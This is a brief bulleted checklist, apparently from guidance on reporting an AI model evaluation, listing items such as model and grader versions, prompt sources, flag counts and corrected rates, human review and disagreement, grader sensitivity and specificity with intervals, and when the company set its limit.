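- the versions of the model and grader, and the tools the model could use
- where the prompts came from, how many there were, and how many times the model answered each one
- the raw number of flags and the corrected rate
- how many flagged and unflagged answers people read, what they found, and how often they disagreed
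- the grader's sensitivity and specificity for this model, with intervals
- what the interval for the rate covers
- the limit, the rule for applying it, and when the company chose them
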